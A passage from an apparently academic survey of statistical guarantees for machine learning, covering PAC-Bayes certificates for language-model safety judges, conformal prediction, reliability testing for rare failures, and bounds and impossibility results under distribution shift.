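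A single setting of a network's 12 million values would usually have a tiny weight. PAC-Bayes bounds, which David McAllester developed in the late 1990s, avoid this problem by certifying a random choice among many settings. If settings are chosen in proportion to their weights from a region that contains a share w of the total weight, the term ln(1/P(h)) becomes roughly ln(1/w). A network that still works after small random changes to its values can use a larger region and get a better bound. *Escaping Parameter Space* (Göring, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists results for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. In 2017, Dziugaite and Roy certified an error of at most about 17% for a network with a test error of about 2.5%. By 2021, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues had a bound of about 2.3% for a network with a test error of about 1.4%. Both certificates apply to networks with random noise in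 their values, but companies usually deploy networks without it.

Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, certify a single fixed model. Their judges are language models that classify a chatbot's answers as safe or unsafe. They took five existing safety filters, with up to 8 billion adjustable values, left those values unchanged, and trained only a small add-on called an adaptor. They then rounded the adaptor's values and compressed it. Because the filter was fixed in advance, the bound's penalty for model size depended only on the adaptor's length in bits.

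One of Lamb and colleagues' adaptors takes up 80 bits, where an earlier format needed 576. The length matters because the margin in the finite-class version of Hoeffding's bound grows with the number of possible adaptors, and there are only 2^80 of them at 80 bits. With 792 labelled cases, the size of the study's smallest data set, the margin is about 19 points for 80 bits and 50 points for 576. Lamb and colleagues used a sharper inequality, but the length of the adaptor has a similar effect there.

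Their largest data set, BeaverTails, has about 300,000 labelled pairs of prompts and answers. Ordinary LoRA adaptors took up between 0.8 and 28 million bits, and their bounds were all vacuous. The shortest adaptors had certified bounds of between 16.9% and 22.6%, depending on the filter, with 95% confidence, but their error on test cases was between 2.1 and 6.7 points higher than with LoRA. The researchers also certified the judges' probabilities, using the average squared difference between each probability and the correct answer.

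The certificate applies only while the chatbot, its settings, its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the mix of users' prompts stay as they were when the labelled cases were collected. A new version of the chatbot would require a new certificate, and so would a new style of attack if it changed the mix of prompts. The original filter must also be independent of the labelled cases. A developer who downloads a filter may find this hard to check without knowing what its makers trained it on.

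A plain held-out test on 200 of the 792 cases would give a Hoeffding margin of about nine points, less than half the margin for the 80-bit adaptor. Lamb and colleagues prefer to use all the labelled data for both training and certification because such data are scarce. They also want to learn which properties of a model are linked to good generalisation. Those are good reasons for the method, but someone who only wants a small error bound may do better with the held-out test.

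### Bounds through a network's representation

Göring and colleagues study how a network arranges its inputs, not how many adjustable values it has. The last layer before the output turns each image into a list of numbers called its representation. A simple classifier can then label a new image by a vote among the training images whose representations are closest to the new image's.

The researchers divided the training data into five parts and trained a network on four of them. On the fifth, they measured how often the vote was wrong and how often the network disagreed with the vote. They then used separate unlabelled images to measure how often this network disagreed with the final network, which was trained on all the data. The final network can be wrong only if the vote is wrong or one of these disagreements occurs, so the sum of the three rates, each with a margin for chance, is an upper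 bound on its error rate.

| Network and images | Test error | Certified error |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 4.7% | 13.0% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 4.3% | 12.4% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 19.4% | 44.6% |
| Small vision transformer, CIFAR-100 | 37.1% | 99.3% |

These are good results for networks that nobody modified to make them easier to certify. But CIFAR-10 has 10,000 labelled test images, and Hoeffding's inequality would certify an error of at most about 5.5% for the ResNet-50 from those alone. The new bound is more interesting as a diagnosis. In another experiment, the researchers added a penalty that pushed apart the representations of images from the same class. Training accuracy stayed near 100%, while test accuracy fell towards 10%, the level expected from guessing.

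Göring and colleagues also used representations from DINOv2, a network trained beforehand on other images. With these, the voting classifier got certificates of 1.4% on CIFAR-10 and 23.1% on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. On ImageNet-V2, a later collection of images for the same classes, the certificate was 43.0%. They calculated this last certificate from labelled ImageNet-V2 images, so although they describe it as an extension to distribution shift, it is another certificate for a known source. It does not show that anyone could have predicted the error before collecting those labels.

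### Conformal prediction

When a single answer is too unreliable, a model can give a set of possible answers instead. Conformal prediction, which Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer set out in *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World* (2005), guarantees how often the set will contain the right one. Suppose a hospital wants this to happen 90% of the time and has 999 labelled cases that it did not use for training:

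1. For each case, it calculates how badly the right answer fits the model's output. This score could be 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right answer.
2. It sorts the 999 scores and takes the 900th smallest as a threshold.
3. For a new patient, it scores every possible diagnosis and keeps those with scores no higher than the threshold.

If all 1,000 cases are independent draws from one source, the score of the new patient's correct diagnosis is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000 scores. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 900, which would put the diagnosis in the set. Tied scores can only raise this chance. The guarantee holds even if the model is poor, but the sets will then contain many diagnoses and be less useful.

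The 90% is an average over all patients. Suppose nine patients in ten have a common type of illness, and the sets contain the right diagnosis for 98% of them. For the remaining tenth, the sets could contain it only 18% of the time, and overall coverage would still be 90%. If 5% of the people at a screening clinic have a tumour, a method that returns "healthy" for everyone has 95% coverage and misses every tumour.

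The hospital can fix this for types of patient it can identify by calculating a separate threshold for each type. This requires enough labelled cases of every type, and it doesn't help with a type that nobody thought to separate. The hospital can also set a threshold for each diagnosis, but a rare disease may have only a handful of labelled cases. The 90% figure is also an average over the possible sets of 999 cases. With one particular set, the true coverage will usually be within about two points of 90%.

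### Failures too rare to observe

For a dangerous system, even a 1% error rate may be far too high. Suppose a system fails with probability p on each independent trial. The probability of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n, or roughly e^(−np). If all n trials pass without a failure, we can rule out with 95% confidence any p for which this probability is below 0.05. Since ln 20 is about 3, the failure rate is at most about 3/n. Showing that a system fails less than once in a million trials therefore takes about three million trials without a failure.

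A single failure raises the requirement to about 4.7 million trials. A system with a true failure rate of one in two million is good enough, but it has only about a 22% chance of passing three million trials without a failure.

Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to self-driving cars in 2016. American drivers have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal crash. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take nearly 14 years to cover that distance. The result would apply to the software that drove those miles, so an update during the test would weaken it.

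Aviation has even stricter requirements. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system that may fail with a probability of one in a billion during a ten-hour mission. This corresponds to an average of ten billion hours between failures. They calculated how long a test would run before its first failure:

| Copies on test | Expected time to the first failure |
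|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also considered whether debugging data could shorten testing. Engineers can record how the failure rate falls as they remove faults and extrapolate to the rate they need. For one experimental program, the extrapolated rate reached the target after 23 faults were removed, but finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years. Faster testing helps only in special cases. If a system receives one input a day and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, the expected test time is 1.3 years. A flight-control system receives at least ten inputs a second, so testing it at that speed saves no time.

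Such requirements can be reasonable. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites the usual limit for civil aircraft of one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, a critical system at that limit has about a 10% chance of causing at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

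### What Bayesian arguments need

The 3/n rule uses only the test results. Engineers usually know more than this, and a Bayesian argument lets them include it. Littlewood and Strigini assume that failures occur at a constant but unknown rate, and use two numbers, a and b, to describe an observer's beliefs about that rate before the test. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another t hours is

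((b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t))^a.

For an observer with no prior knowledge, a is 1 and b is 0, so this becomes t₀ / (t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is an even chance that the system will run for another 1,000 without one. An even chance of surviving a billion hours requires a billion hours of failure-free testing.

When a is 1, a prior belief has the same effect as b extra hours of successful testing. Suppose b is one million. Before the test, the observer gives the system an even chance of running for 1,000,000 hours without failing, and a successful 1,000-hour test raises that figure to only 1,001,000 hours. Nearly all the confidence comes from the prior, so the certificate is no stronger than the evidence for the prior.

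The reliability of a developer's earlier products is one possible source of evidence about a new one. If a method has produced n sufficiently reliable systems in n attempts, and we knew nothing about the method beforehand, the probability that the next system will also be reliable enough is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the chance of failure is still one in twelve. The formula also depends on the new project being like the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini know of no way to measure similarity between software products. Combining a good record with a long test gives more confidence than either alone, but they do not expect a dramatic improvement.

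Separate teams can also write several versions of a program and combine the outputs by vote. If the versions failed independently, three programs that each failed once in a thousand inputs would all fail on the same input only once in a billion. But some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails, the others are more likely to fail too. Butler and Finelli argue that no feasible experiment could establish independence at such low failure rates.

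Littlewood and Strigini concluded in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that their basic message was still valid. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests possible, but this left more doubt about whether the simulation was realistic and whether testers could recognise every wrong output. They also put more emphasis on the "probability of perfection". If an inspector is justifiably 99% confident that a short program contains no faults, the probability that it will ever fail because of a fault is at most 1%, however long it runs. This argument does not apply to a classifier that is known to make mistakes.

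The calculations are still useful despite these limits, especially for modest targets. Supporting a claim of at most one failure in a thousand trials takes about 3,000 successful trials, which many developers can run. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014), an overview of research for the British Ministry of Defence, accepts that the calculations will not suit all software, but argues that engineers who ignore them where they do fit may miss chances to reduce risk. For language models, researchers also try to forecast rare failures from more common ones, which requires assuming how the two are related.

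### Has learning theory answered Hume?

In *Reliable Reasoning* (2007), the philosopher Gilbert Harman and the engineer Sanjeev Kulkarni argue that these results respond to one form of the problem of induction, which asks what we can prove about induction by reasoning alone. They summarise the argument in Abstracta's *Special Issue III* (2009), a symposium on the book. They rely on the same guarantee as Sterkenburg and Grünwald, for the rule in a class that makes the fewest mistakes on the data. This guarantee holds for every probability distribution if and only if the class has a finite VC dimension.

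Kino Zhao objects that we cannot always tell whether a class has a finite VC dimension. The family of sine curves has an infinite one, for example, and Zhao proves that no algorithm can settle the question for every class definable by a formula of arithmetic. Zhao accepts that we can usually settle it for a particular class. A developer has only one class to certify, so the objection weakens the case for a general test of reliable induction more than it weakens any actual certificate.

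In the symposium, Michael Strevens objects that theories of this kind justify methods but not the conclusions they reach. A passenger about to board an aircraft wants to know that the aerodynamic theory behind it is sound, and would take little comfort from learning that scientists found the theory by a method that eventually reaches the truth. This is a fair criticism of the method for ravens, which may take any length of time to reach the truth, but less so of the PAC bounds, which give an error rate after a definite number of cases. Harman and Kulkarni reply that their theory is about how to classify the next items, and that they never meant it to cover all scientific reasoning.

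Glenn Shafer raises a more serious objection in Abstracta, which is that the guarantee holds for any distribution but requires the data and the new cases to come from the same one. He recalls that in 1703 Jacob Bernoulli told Leibniz about his law of large numbers. Bernoulli thought that if the younger person had outlived the older in 1,000 pairs, and the reverse had happened in 500, he could safely conclude that the first outcome was twice as probable. Leibniz answered that "new diseases attack mankind", so past deaths set no limits on future ones. More pairs would have made Bernoulli's estimate more precise, but would not have ruled out such a change.

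Shafer adds that statistical tests generally show that order matters in the data sets used in machine learning. Researchers therefore shuffle the data before applying methods that assume it doesn't. Shuffling makes the training and held-out cases alike, so the held-out bound is valid for the collection as a whole. But it also mixes early cases with late ones, so the test score no longer shows whether the source was changing.

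Harman and Kulkarni reply that the assumption is reasonable in some situations, such as reading handwritten postcodes, and that the theory works well enough if conditions change slowly. Mathematicians have extended the theory to some processes that change over time, and reweighting the data can sometimes correct for a known change in the mix of cases. Harman and Kulkarni's reply is a good defence of using the theory, but it relies on knowledge about handwriting and the post that the theory does not supply. A post office can check that knowledge by having people read a sample of each week's envelopes, but only after the envelopes have arrived.

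## Guarantees when new cases come from a different source

Many users of a learned system cannot check a sample of its answers until much later. A hospital, for example, has its new patients' scans long before it knows which of them turned out to be ill. The system's developers then have labelled cases from the training distribution and unlabelled ones from the deployment distribution, and would like to use both to estimate its accuracy in deployment. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proved that no method can do this in general without an assumption about how the source has changed.

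### Two accuracies from the same data

Suppose the right answer in each case is 0 or 1, and the only input is a signal x, also 0 or 1. In training, the two answers are equally common. The signal is 1 in 90% of cases with answer 1 and in 30% of cases with answer 0. A classifier that outputs x is therefore right in 90% of cases with answer 1 and 70% of cases with answer 0, so its accuracy in training is 80%. The signal is 1 in 60% of training cases, but in 84% of the cases the classifier is later used on.

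One explanation is label shift, in which the frequencies of the answers have changed but the signal is as likely to be 1 for each answer as before. If a share q of the new cases has answer 1, the share with signal 1 is 0.9q + 0.3(1 − q), which equals 0.84 when q is 0.9. The accuracy on the new cases is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.7, or 88%.

Another explanation is covariate shift, in which each signal value is right as often as it was in training. Of every 100 training cases, 60 had a signal of 1, and 45 of those had answer 1, so a signal of 1 was right 75% of the time. A signal of 0 was right in 35 of the other 40 cases, or 87.5%. In use, 84% of cases have a signal of 1, so the accuracy is 0.84 × 0.75 + 0.16 × 0.875, or 77%.

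| | Under label shift | Under covariate shift |
|---|---|---|
| Share of new cases with answer 1 | 90% | 65% |
| Accuracy of the classifier that outputs x | 88% | 77% |
| Accuracy of always answering 1 | 90% | 65% |

Under both explanations, the unlabelled data are 84% ones and 16% zeros, so collecting more would only make the 84% figure more precise. If the shift can be of any kind, the range of possible accuracy for the classifier is even wider, from 0% to 100%, because the new answers might never equal the signal or always equal it.

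Garg and colleagues show that we can work out the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier only if our assumptions and the data together allow just one P(y | x) for the new cases. Suppose someone could tell us that the two classifiers in the table are 88% and 90% accurate. The second always answers 1, so 90% of the new cases must have answer 1. Algebra then shows that 81% of all cases have signal 1 and answer 1, and 9% have signal 0 and answer 1. Even a signal of 0 therefore goes with answer 1 in nine cases out of 16, so always answering 1 is the best policy. Estimating the accuracy of every classifier is thus as hard as finding the best one.

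Knowledge of the subject can sometimes give a reason to assume label shift, as when the answer is an illness and the signal is a symptom. But that reason comes from medicine, and the 84% would have been the same even if that knowledge were false.

Despite the theorem, good estimates are still possible when an assumption happens to hold. Garg and colleagues propose Average Thresholded Confidence, which uses the classifier's own confidence. The developer chooses a confidence threshold so that, among labelled cases from the original source, the share below it equals the classifier's error rate. The estimated error in use is then the share of new cases below the same threshold. On a range of image and text collections with corrupted, re-collected or unfamiliar inputs, the method's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that every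 method must fail on some shifts, including theirs and those that use agreement between models. Their method assumes that low confidence will keep the same relation to error, which a developer cannot check without new labels.

### Reweighting the labelled cases

A developer who is confident that a shift is a covariate shift can make the old cases imitate the new mix of inputs. Each labelled case gets the weight

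w(x) = Q(x) / P(x),

where P(x) is the frequency of its input in training and Q(x) the frequency in use. In the example, cases with a signal of 1 get a weight of 0.84/0.60, or 1.4, and the others get 0.16/0.40, or 0.4. The classifier's mistakes made up 20% of the training cases: 15% had a signal of 1 and 5% had a signal of 0. The weighted error is therefore 15% × 1.4 + 5% × 0.4, which is 23% and gives the accuracy of 77% again. Under label shift, the weights depend on the answers instead. They are 1.8 for answer 1 and 0.2 for answer 0, and the weighted error is 12%.

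Developers can also use the weights to train a new model, and statisticians have used them to extend conformal prediction to known covariate shifts. If the weights are correct, none of these uses requires labels from the place where the model will be used.

The method requires overlap, which means that every input that can occur in use could also have occurred in training. If images with a yellow corner could not have occurred in training, calculating their weight would involve dividing by zero, and no labelled image could stand in for them. Even with overlap, the estimate can be unreliable if inputs that are common in use were rare in training. Suppose that one type of patient makes up one in 1,000 training cases and one in ten cases in use. Each of these patients then has a weight of 100. Among 10,000 labelled cases there will be only about ten such patients, and each mistake on one of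 them adds a percentage point to the estimated error.

For most real inputs, even calculating the weights is hard. Two photographs are almost never identical, so a developer can't count how often each one occurs and has to estimate the weights with another model. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, proved that the total number of cases a learner needs can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. This holds even under very strong assumptions about how the two sources are related, and even if some rule in a small class makes no errors in use. They also found settings in which most of these cases can be unlabelled inputs from the place of use, which are often easy to collect. In those settings, the number of labelled cases needed depends on the VC dimension much as it does without a shift.

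### A bound with an unmeasurable term

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, avoid weights and do not assume that P(y | x) stays the same. Their bound holds for every rule h in a hypothesis class:

err_Q(h) ≤ err_P(h) + D + λ.

Here err_P(h) is the expected error on the training distribution, and err_Q(h) is the expected error in use. D is the largest difference, over all pairs of rules in the class, between how often the two rules disagree on training inputs and how often they disagree on inputs in use. It equals half of what Ben-David and colleagues call the divergence. λ, which also appears in the noisy version of the theorem about sparse rules, is the lowest total of err_P and err_Q that any single rule in the class can achieve.

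The proof is short. Let h* be the rule that achieves λ.

1. In use, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two rules disagree. So err_Q(h) is at most err_Q(h*) plus their rate of disagreement in use.
2. By the definition of D, that rate is at most D higher than their rate of disagreement in training.
3. In training, the two rules can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so they disagree at a rate of at most err_P(h) + err_P(h*).

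Adding these up gives the bound, because err_P(h*) + err_Q(h*) is λ.

The red pixel example is a best case for the bound. Suppose the class contains only the ordinary rule and the reversing rule, and one in ten images in use has a yellow corner, as before. D is then 10%, because the two rules disagree only on those images, and λ is zero, because the ordinary rule is always right. Since both rules fit the training images, the bound on each rule's error is 10%. The reversing rule's error is exactly 10%, but the bound does not distinguish that rule from the ordinary one, which makes no errors.

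A developer can estimate D without labels by training a second classifier to distinguish inputs seen in use from training inputs. If the best such classifier does no better than guessing, D is close to zero. The estimate needs a margin for chance, which Ben-David and colleagues include in the full version of the bound. For classifiers that divide a plane with a straight line, at 95% confidence, I calculate from their formula that the margin is about 32 percentage points with 10,000 unlabelled inputs of each kind, and about four points with a million of each.

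The margin grows with the VC dimension, so for a large neural network the number of inputs needed is far out of reach.

Unlike the other terms, λ can't be measured without correct labels for cases from the new source. Ben-David and colleagues give the example of a spam filter that learns from current users' messages and then serves a new user. If users broadly agree on what counts as spam, some rule works for all of them and λ is small. λ is larger if the new user wants the newsletters that everyone else throws away, even though her unlabelled inbox may look just like theirs.

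In the example with the signal, λ makes the bound useless. Only four rules are possible, and the one with the lowest combined error on both sources is the classifier that outputs x. λ is therefore that classifier's training error plus its error in use, so the bound on its error in use already includes that error.

Once the new user has marked a few messages as spam, the developer can train on a mixture, giving weight α to mistakes on her messages and 1 − α to mistakes on everybody else's. The part of the bound that comes from the shift then shrinks from D + λ to (1 − α)(D + λ). With α at 0.8, it falls to a fifth of its original size. A larger α also makes the result depend more heavily on her few messages, so the best α balances the two effects.

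The bound also inspired methods that try to make D small by training a network to represent inputs so that the two sources look alike, while keeping the training error low. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) warns that such a method can achieve its objective perfectly and still have arbitrarily large error in use. For instance, a network could represent the new cats exactly as it represented the old dogs, and the new dogs as it represented the old cats. If cats and dogs are equally common, the two sources would look identical, so D would be zero, and the training error could be zero too. But λ would be large, and every new answer would be wrong.

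### Assumptions that are not enough

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) considers learners that receive labelled training cases and unlabelled inputs from the place of use. It proves that no such learner is guaranteed to succeed under covariate shift, where P(y | x) does not change, if only one of two further conditions holds. These conditions are that the inputs are similar (D is small) and that a single rule does well on both sources (λ is small).

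Their example of similar inputs under covariate shift uses points on a line, but houses on a street, numbered from 1 to 1,000, work equally well. The training cases are all odd-numbered houses with answer 0, and the cases in use are all even-numbered houses with answer 1. Each available rule gives answer 1 to every house below some number and 0 to the rest.

Two such rules disagree on a single stretch of the street, and any stretch contains almost equal shares of the odd and even houses, so D is only 0.2%. No house changes its answer, so the shift counts as a covariate shift. Yet the rule that fits the training cases perfectly gives every house answer 0, and is wrong about every house it is used on. The problem appears in the unmeasured term, λ, which is 1. Requiring overlap would not help much. Ben-David and colleagues point out that the difficulty remains even if the missing points are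 given some tiny probability.

The corner pixel can illustrate the other failure, in which a good joint rule exists but the inputs are not similar. Suppose every image in use has a yellow corner, and the learner doesn't know whether the ordinary rule or the reversing rule is true. Whichever is true, one rule in the class is perfect on both sources, and no image changes its label. But the learner sees the same training cases and unlabelled images either way, so whatever it does, it will be wrong on at least half the images in use under one of the two rules. People know which rule is true of cats, but they may not know it for a new disease or a new type of financial fraud.

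The same paper shows that reweighting can do harm. It describes pairs of tasks that look identical in all the available data, yet reweighting greatly improves the result in one and makes it much worse in the other. The signal example has a milder version of this problem. A developer who assumed label shift would reweight the answers, find that always answering 1 was best, and switch to it. This would gain two percentage points of accuracy under label shift but lose 12 under covariate shift.

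These are worst cases, and Ben-David and colleagues accept that people, animals and programs often adapt to new conditions. They thought the subject lacked assumptions that an expert in the field could judge, that mathematicians could state precisely, and that were strong enough to support a guarantee. Very few of the assumptions in use, they thought, met all three requirements. The expert's judgement matters most for a certificate. A doctor may have a sensible opinion on whether a disease looks the same in two hospitals, but hardly anyone has an intuition about the lowest joint error in a class of neural networks.

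### Learners that may refuse

The impossibility theorems apply to learners that must always answer. Stronger guarantees are possible for a learner that may decline some cases or a whole deployment. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) gives an algorithm that takes labelled training cases and the actual unlabelled test cases, which an adversary with full knowledge of the system may have chosen, and produces a classifier that can abstain. For any class of rules that has a finite VC dimension and contains the true rule, the classifier is guaranteed to give few wrong answers on the test cases and to abstain rarely on cases from the training distribution. Nobody previously had such a guarantee for arbitrary shifts, even for rules as simple as an interval on a line.

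If every image in use had a yellow corner and both rules were in the class, a classifier with this guarantee would have to abstain on most of the images, because it couldn't determine which labels were right. The guarantee would still hold, because it limits abstention only on images like those in training. It also requires the true rule to stay the same, because a change in the labels alone would not cause the algorithm to abstain.

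Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, study learners that accept or reject a deployment as a whole. The learner sees labelled training cases and unlabelled inputs from the place of use. It then either rejects, or accepts and returns a rule. In the simplest version, a rule in the class is perfect on both sources, and the learner has to meet two conditions:

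- Soundness: the probability that it accepts and returns a rule with an expected error above ε in use is at most δ.
- Completeness: if the inputs in use have the same distribution as in training, it accepts with probability at least 1 − δ.

Soundness does not guarantee that an accepted rule is good with probability 1 − δ. If δ is 5% and a company tries the learner only on deployments that the learner ought to reject, the learner could still accept one in 20 of them, and every acceptance would be a mistake.

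A two-dimensional example shows one way to build such a learner. Suppose the true rule divides the plane with a straight line through the centre, and the training cases have fixed the line's direction to within one degree either way. The answer is then uncertain only for inputs in two narrow wedges, which together cover four degrees out of 360. If the inputs are spread evenly in all directions, about 1.1% of them fall in the wedges. The learner counts how many of the new inputs fall there and accepts only if the share is small, regardless of how the other inputs have moved.

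Another method calculates the average of each feature in the new inputs, the average product of each pair of features, and so on up to products of k features, and rejects if any of these averages differs noticeably from its value in training. Otherwise, it fits a polynomial to the training cases and uses its sign as the answer. This works because the squared difference between two polynomials is also a polynomial, so its average depends only on these averages. Two polynomials that are close in training must therefore be close on the new inputs. The method also requires polynomials that closely approximate the true rule from above and below. Klivans and colleagues prove that such polynomials exist for decision trees and several other classes.

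Completeness guarantees acceptance only when nothing about the inputs has changed, so a learner may reject a harmless shift. For example, the method based on averages rejects if the corner pixel's average colour has moved from red towards yellow, even when the colour has no bearing on the answer. A rejection therefore means only that the certificate is unavailable, and the model may still do well.

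When no rule in the class is perfect on both sources, soundness allows an error of up to ε plus a multiple of λ. Klivans and colleagues prove that no learner of this type can avoid some dependence on λ. The tests cannot measure λ because they examine inputs, while λ depends on answers that nobody has seen.

The efficient algorithms also require the training inputs to follow a convenient distribution, such as a normal distribution or independent fair coin tosses. For some classes, no efficient algorithm exists. Ordinary learning of convex sets takes time that grows roughly as 2^√d, where d is the number of features, but any learner that meets the two conditions needs time that grows as 2 to a power proportional to d. For 100 features, ignoring constants and smaller factors, ordinary learning takes 2^10 steps and a learner that meets the conditions takes 2^100.

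*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to networks that predict a number. Error is now the square root of the average squared difference between the prediction and the right answer. If the learner accepts, the error in use is at most the lowest training error in the class, plus λ, plus ε. This guarantee requires weaker conditions on the training inputs than earlier work did, and none on the inputs in use. It does require some limit on the size of the right answers in use, and the researchers prove that such a limit is necessary. Without it, a few enormous values, too rare to affect any test, could make the error arbitrarily large.

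For networks with one hidden layer and a smooth S-shaped response, the algorithm runs in polynomial time. For deeper networks of a more general type, the exponent in the running-time bound includes a factor of 2^(t−1), where t is the number of layers. With 18 layers, that factor is 131,072.

| Learner | What acceptance certifies | When it promises to accept | What remains unobserved |
|---|---|---|---|
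| Goldwasser and colleagues | Few of the test cases get a wrong answer | On most cases from the training distribution | Whether the true rule is in the class and has stayed the same |
| Klivans and colleagues | An expected error in use of at most ε plus a multiple of λ | When the inputs have the same distribution as in training | λ |
| Chandrasekaran and colleagues | An error in use of at most the best training error plus λ plus ε | When the inputs have the same distribution as in training | λ, and the size of the answers in use |

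These learners produce their certificates after receiving inputs from the place of use but before receiving any of the answers. A hospital that can collect a month of scans before switching a system on can therefore certify it in time, but a manufacturer cannot certify a product this way before choosing its customers.

### Certificates under simulated shifts

Many companies already let a model act only when it seems confident, and pass the other cases to a person. In *Available Guardrails*, Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) study how to certify that such a system is right in at least 90% of the cases it handles itself. They start with how many of those cases must be labelled when new cases come from the same source. If the true error rate is 5%, a developer needs 179 labelled cases for an 80% chance of obtaining the certificate at 95% confidence. Certifying 50 groups of cases separately takes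 450 labelled cases per group at that error rate, and 13,407 per group if the true error rate is 9%, close to the 10% limit.

The researchers then tested deliberate changes in conditions using CLINC150, a collection of requests to a digital assistant. The model has to identify what the user wants, and some requests are outside its scope. They ran five trained models through 11 scenarios, repeating each scenario 30 times per model. In some scenarios, they changed the share of out-of-scope requests, which is a label shift. In others, they left the requests unchanged and turned a fraction of the model's confident correct answers into errors, so that only P(y | x) changed.

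| Shift | Response | Precision | Share of cases handled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of requests out of scope | Reweighting with the true ratios | 93.5% | 45.5% |
| 30% of requests out of scope | Reweighting with estimated ratios | 86.7% | 68.7% |
| 5% of confident correct answers turned into errors | New labels | 91.3% | 51.7% |
| 10% of confident correct answers turned into errors | New labels | No certificate | 0% |

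Precision is the share of handled cases that the model gets right. When 30% of requests were out of scope, the unadjusted system's precision fell to 75.3%, below the 90% target, even though its certificate was valid for the original mix of requests. Reweighting fixed this if the developer knew the true ratios, but the system then handled fewer than half of the requests. With estimated ratios, it handled more requests but missed the target.

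When only P(y | x) changed, reweighting had no effect because each input was as frequent as before, so every weight was 1. New labels restored the certificate at the milder level, but about half the requests were again lost. At the 10% level, no repetition produced a certificate.

Priye and colleagues also tested how quickly a monitor would detect a shift. The monitor labelled 5% of the traffic and tracked two warning signals at 40 checkpoints. Within 2,000 probes, it detected a 2.5% shift in P(y | x) only 11.3% of the time. A small shift of this type can therefore go undetected for a long time, during which the certificate no longer applies.

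The researchers produced these shifts artificially and changed one thing at a time in each scenario. A real shift may combine several changes, and the developer would then also have to work out which remedy to apply. The researchers therefore probably tested the remedies under easier conditions than a developer would meet in practice, at least where the developer received the true ratios.

### Calm and crisis

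Some environments switch between conditions that have occurred before, so a developer might hope to forecast the mix. Poudel (2026), in *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift*, a preprint by an independent researcher, considers a world that alternates between calm and crisis. Let π be the share of crisis in the training data and π′ the share in the future. Let R₀ and R₁ be a model's expected error in calm and in crisis. Then

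future error − error on the training mix = (π′ − π)(R₁ − R₀).

For example, if a model is wrong 20% of the time in calm conditions and 50% of the time in a crisis, and the share of crisis cases rises from 10% to 40%, its error rises by 0.3 × 0.3, or nine percentage points. Since R₁ − R₀ differs from model to model, Poudel replaces it with D, the divergence between calm and crisis inputs. The penalty is then |π′ − π| × D, plus a term λ if no rule is perfect in both conditions.

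He tested the penalty on daily prices from 2000 to 2025 for ten stock indices in North America, Europe and Asia. A statistical model used the returns and their recent volatility to label each day as calm or crisis. Five types of model, from logistic regression to a small neural network, learned to predict whether an index would rise or fall the next day. Each was trained on eight years of data and tested on the next two, which gave 84 periods.

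When Poudel calculated the penalty from the share of crisis days that actually followed, its rank correlation with the size of the models' change in error was 0.729 (95% interval 0.635 to 0.801). The correlation was positive for all ten indices. When he used only the training data, it was 0.084, and the interval included zero. Calm and crisis were easy to tell apart, with D at about 0.93, but the training data did not show what share of the days ahead would be crisis days.

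The high correlation is less impressive than it looks. Poudel calculated the change in error from the identity above, which contains the factor π′ − π. The penalty contains the same factor, and D hardly varied, so the change in error and the penalty were bound to be related.

The low correlation is more informative, but it comes from one particular forecast. Poudel estimated the future share of crisis days using the daily probability of passing from calm to crisis, which is a poor guide to the share over the next two years. If a crisis has a 1% chance of starting on a calm day and a 2% chance of ending on a crisis day, a third of all days will be crisis days in the long run. A developer could use the long-run share instead, but an estimate of it from the training years would be close to the share of crisis days in those years, so it would predict almost no mismatch, whatever the actual mismatch.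 A better forecast would need information from outside the training data, such as knowledge of the economy.

Poudel also proves a lower bound for models that train only in calm conditions. He constructs two worlds that differ only in a crisis, so the training data are the same in both. Any learner will therefore do worse than the best rule in at least one of them, by at least D times the probability that a crisis comes next. More calm data do not reduce this loss, but with data from a crisis it shrinks roughly with the square root of the effective number of cases. That number is smaller than the number of days because neighbouring days resemble each other.

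## Testing systems under changed conditions

Data from a crisis reduce that loss because somebody has observed the right answers after conditions changed. Developers can often make similar observations before deployment with an out-of-distribution (OOD) test, in which they run a model on labelled cases that differ from its training cases in a chosen way. The labels give the tester the right answers, so the test doesn't require an assumption about P(y | x). How much the tester can infer about deployment depends on where the changed cases came from.

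### Collecting the same kind of data again

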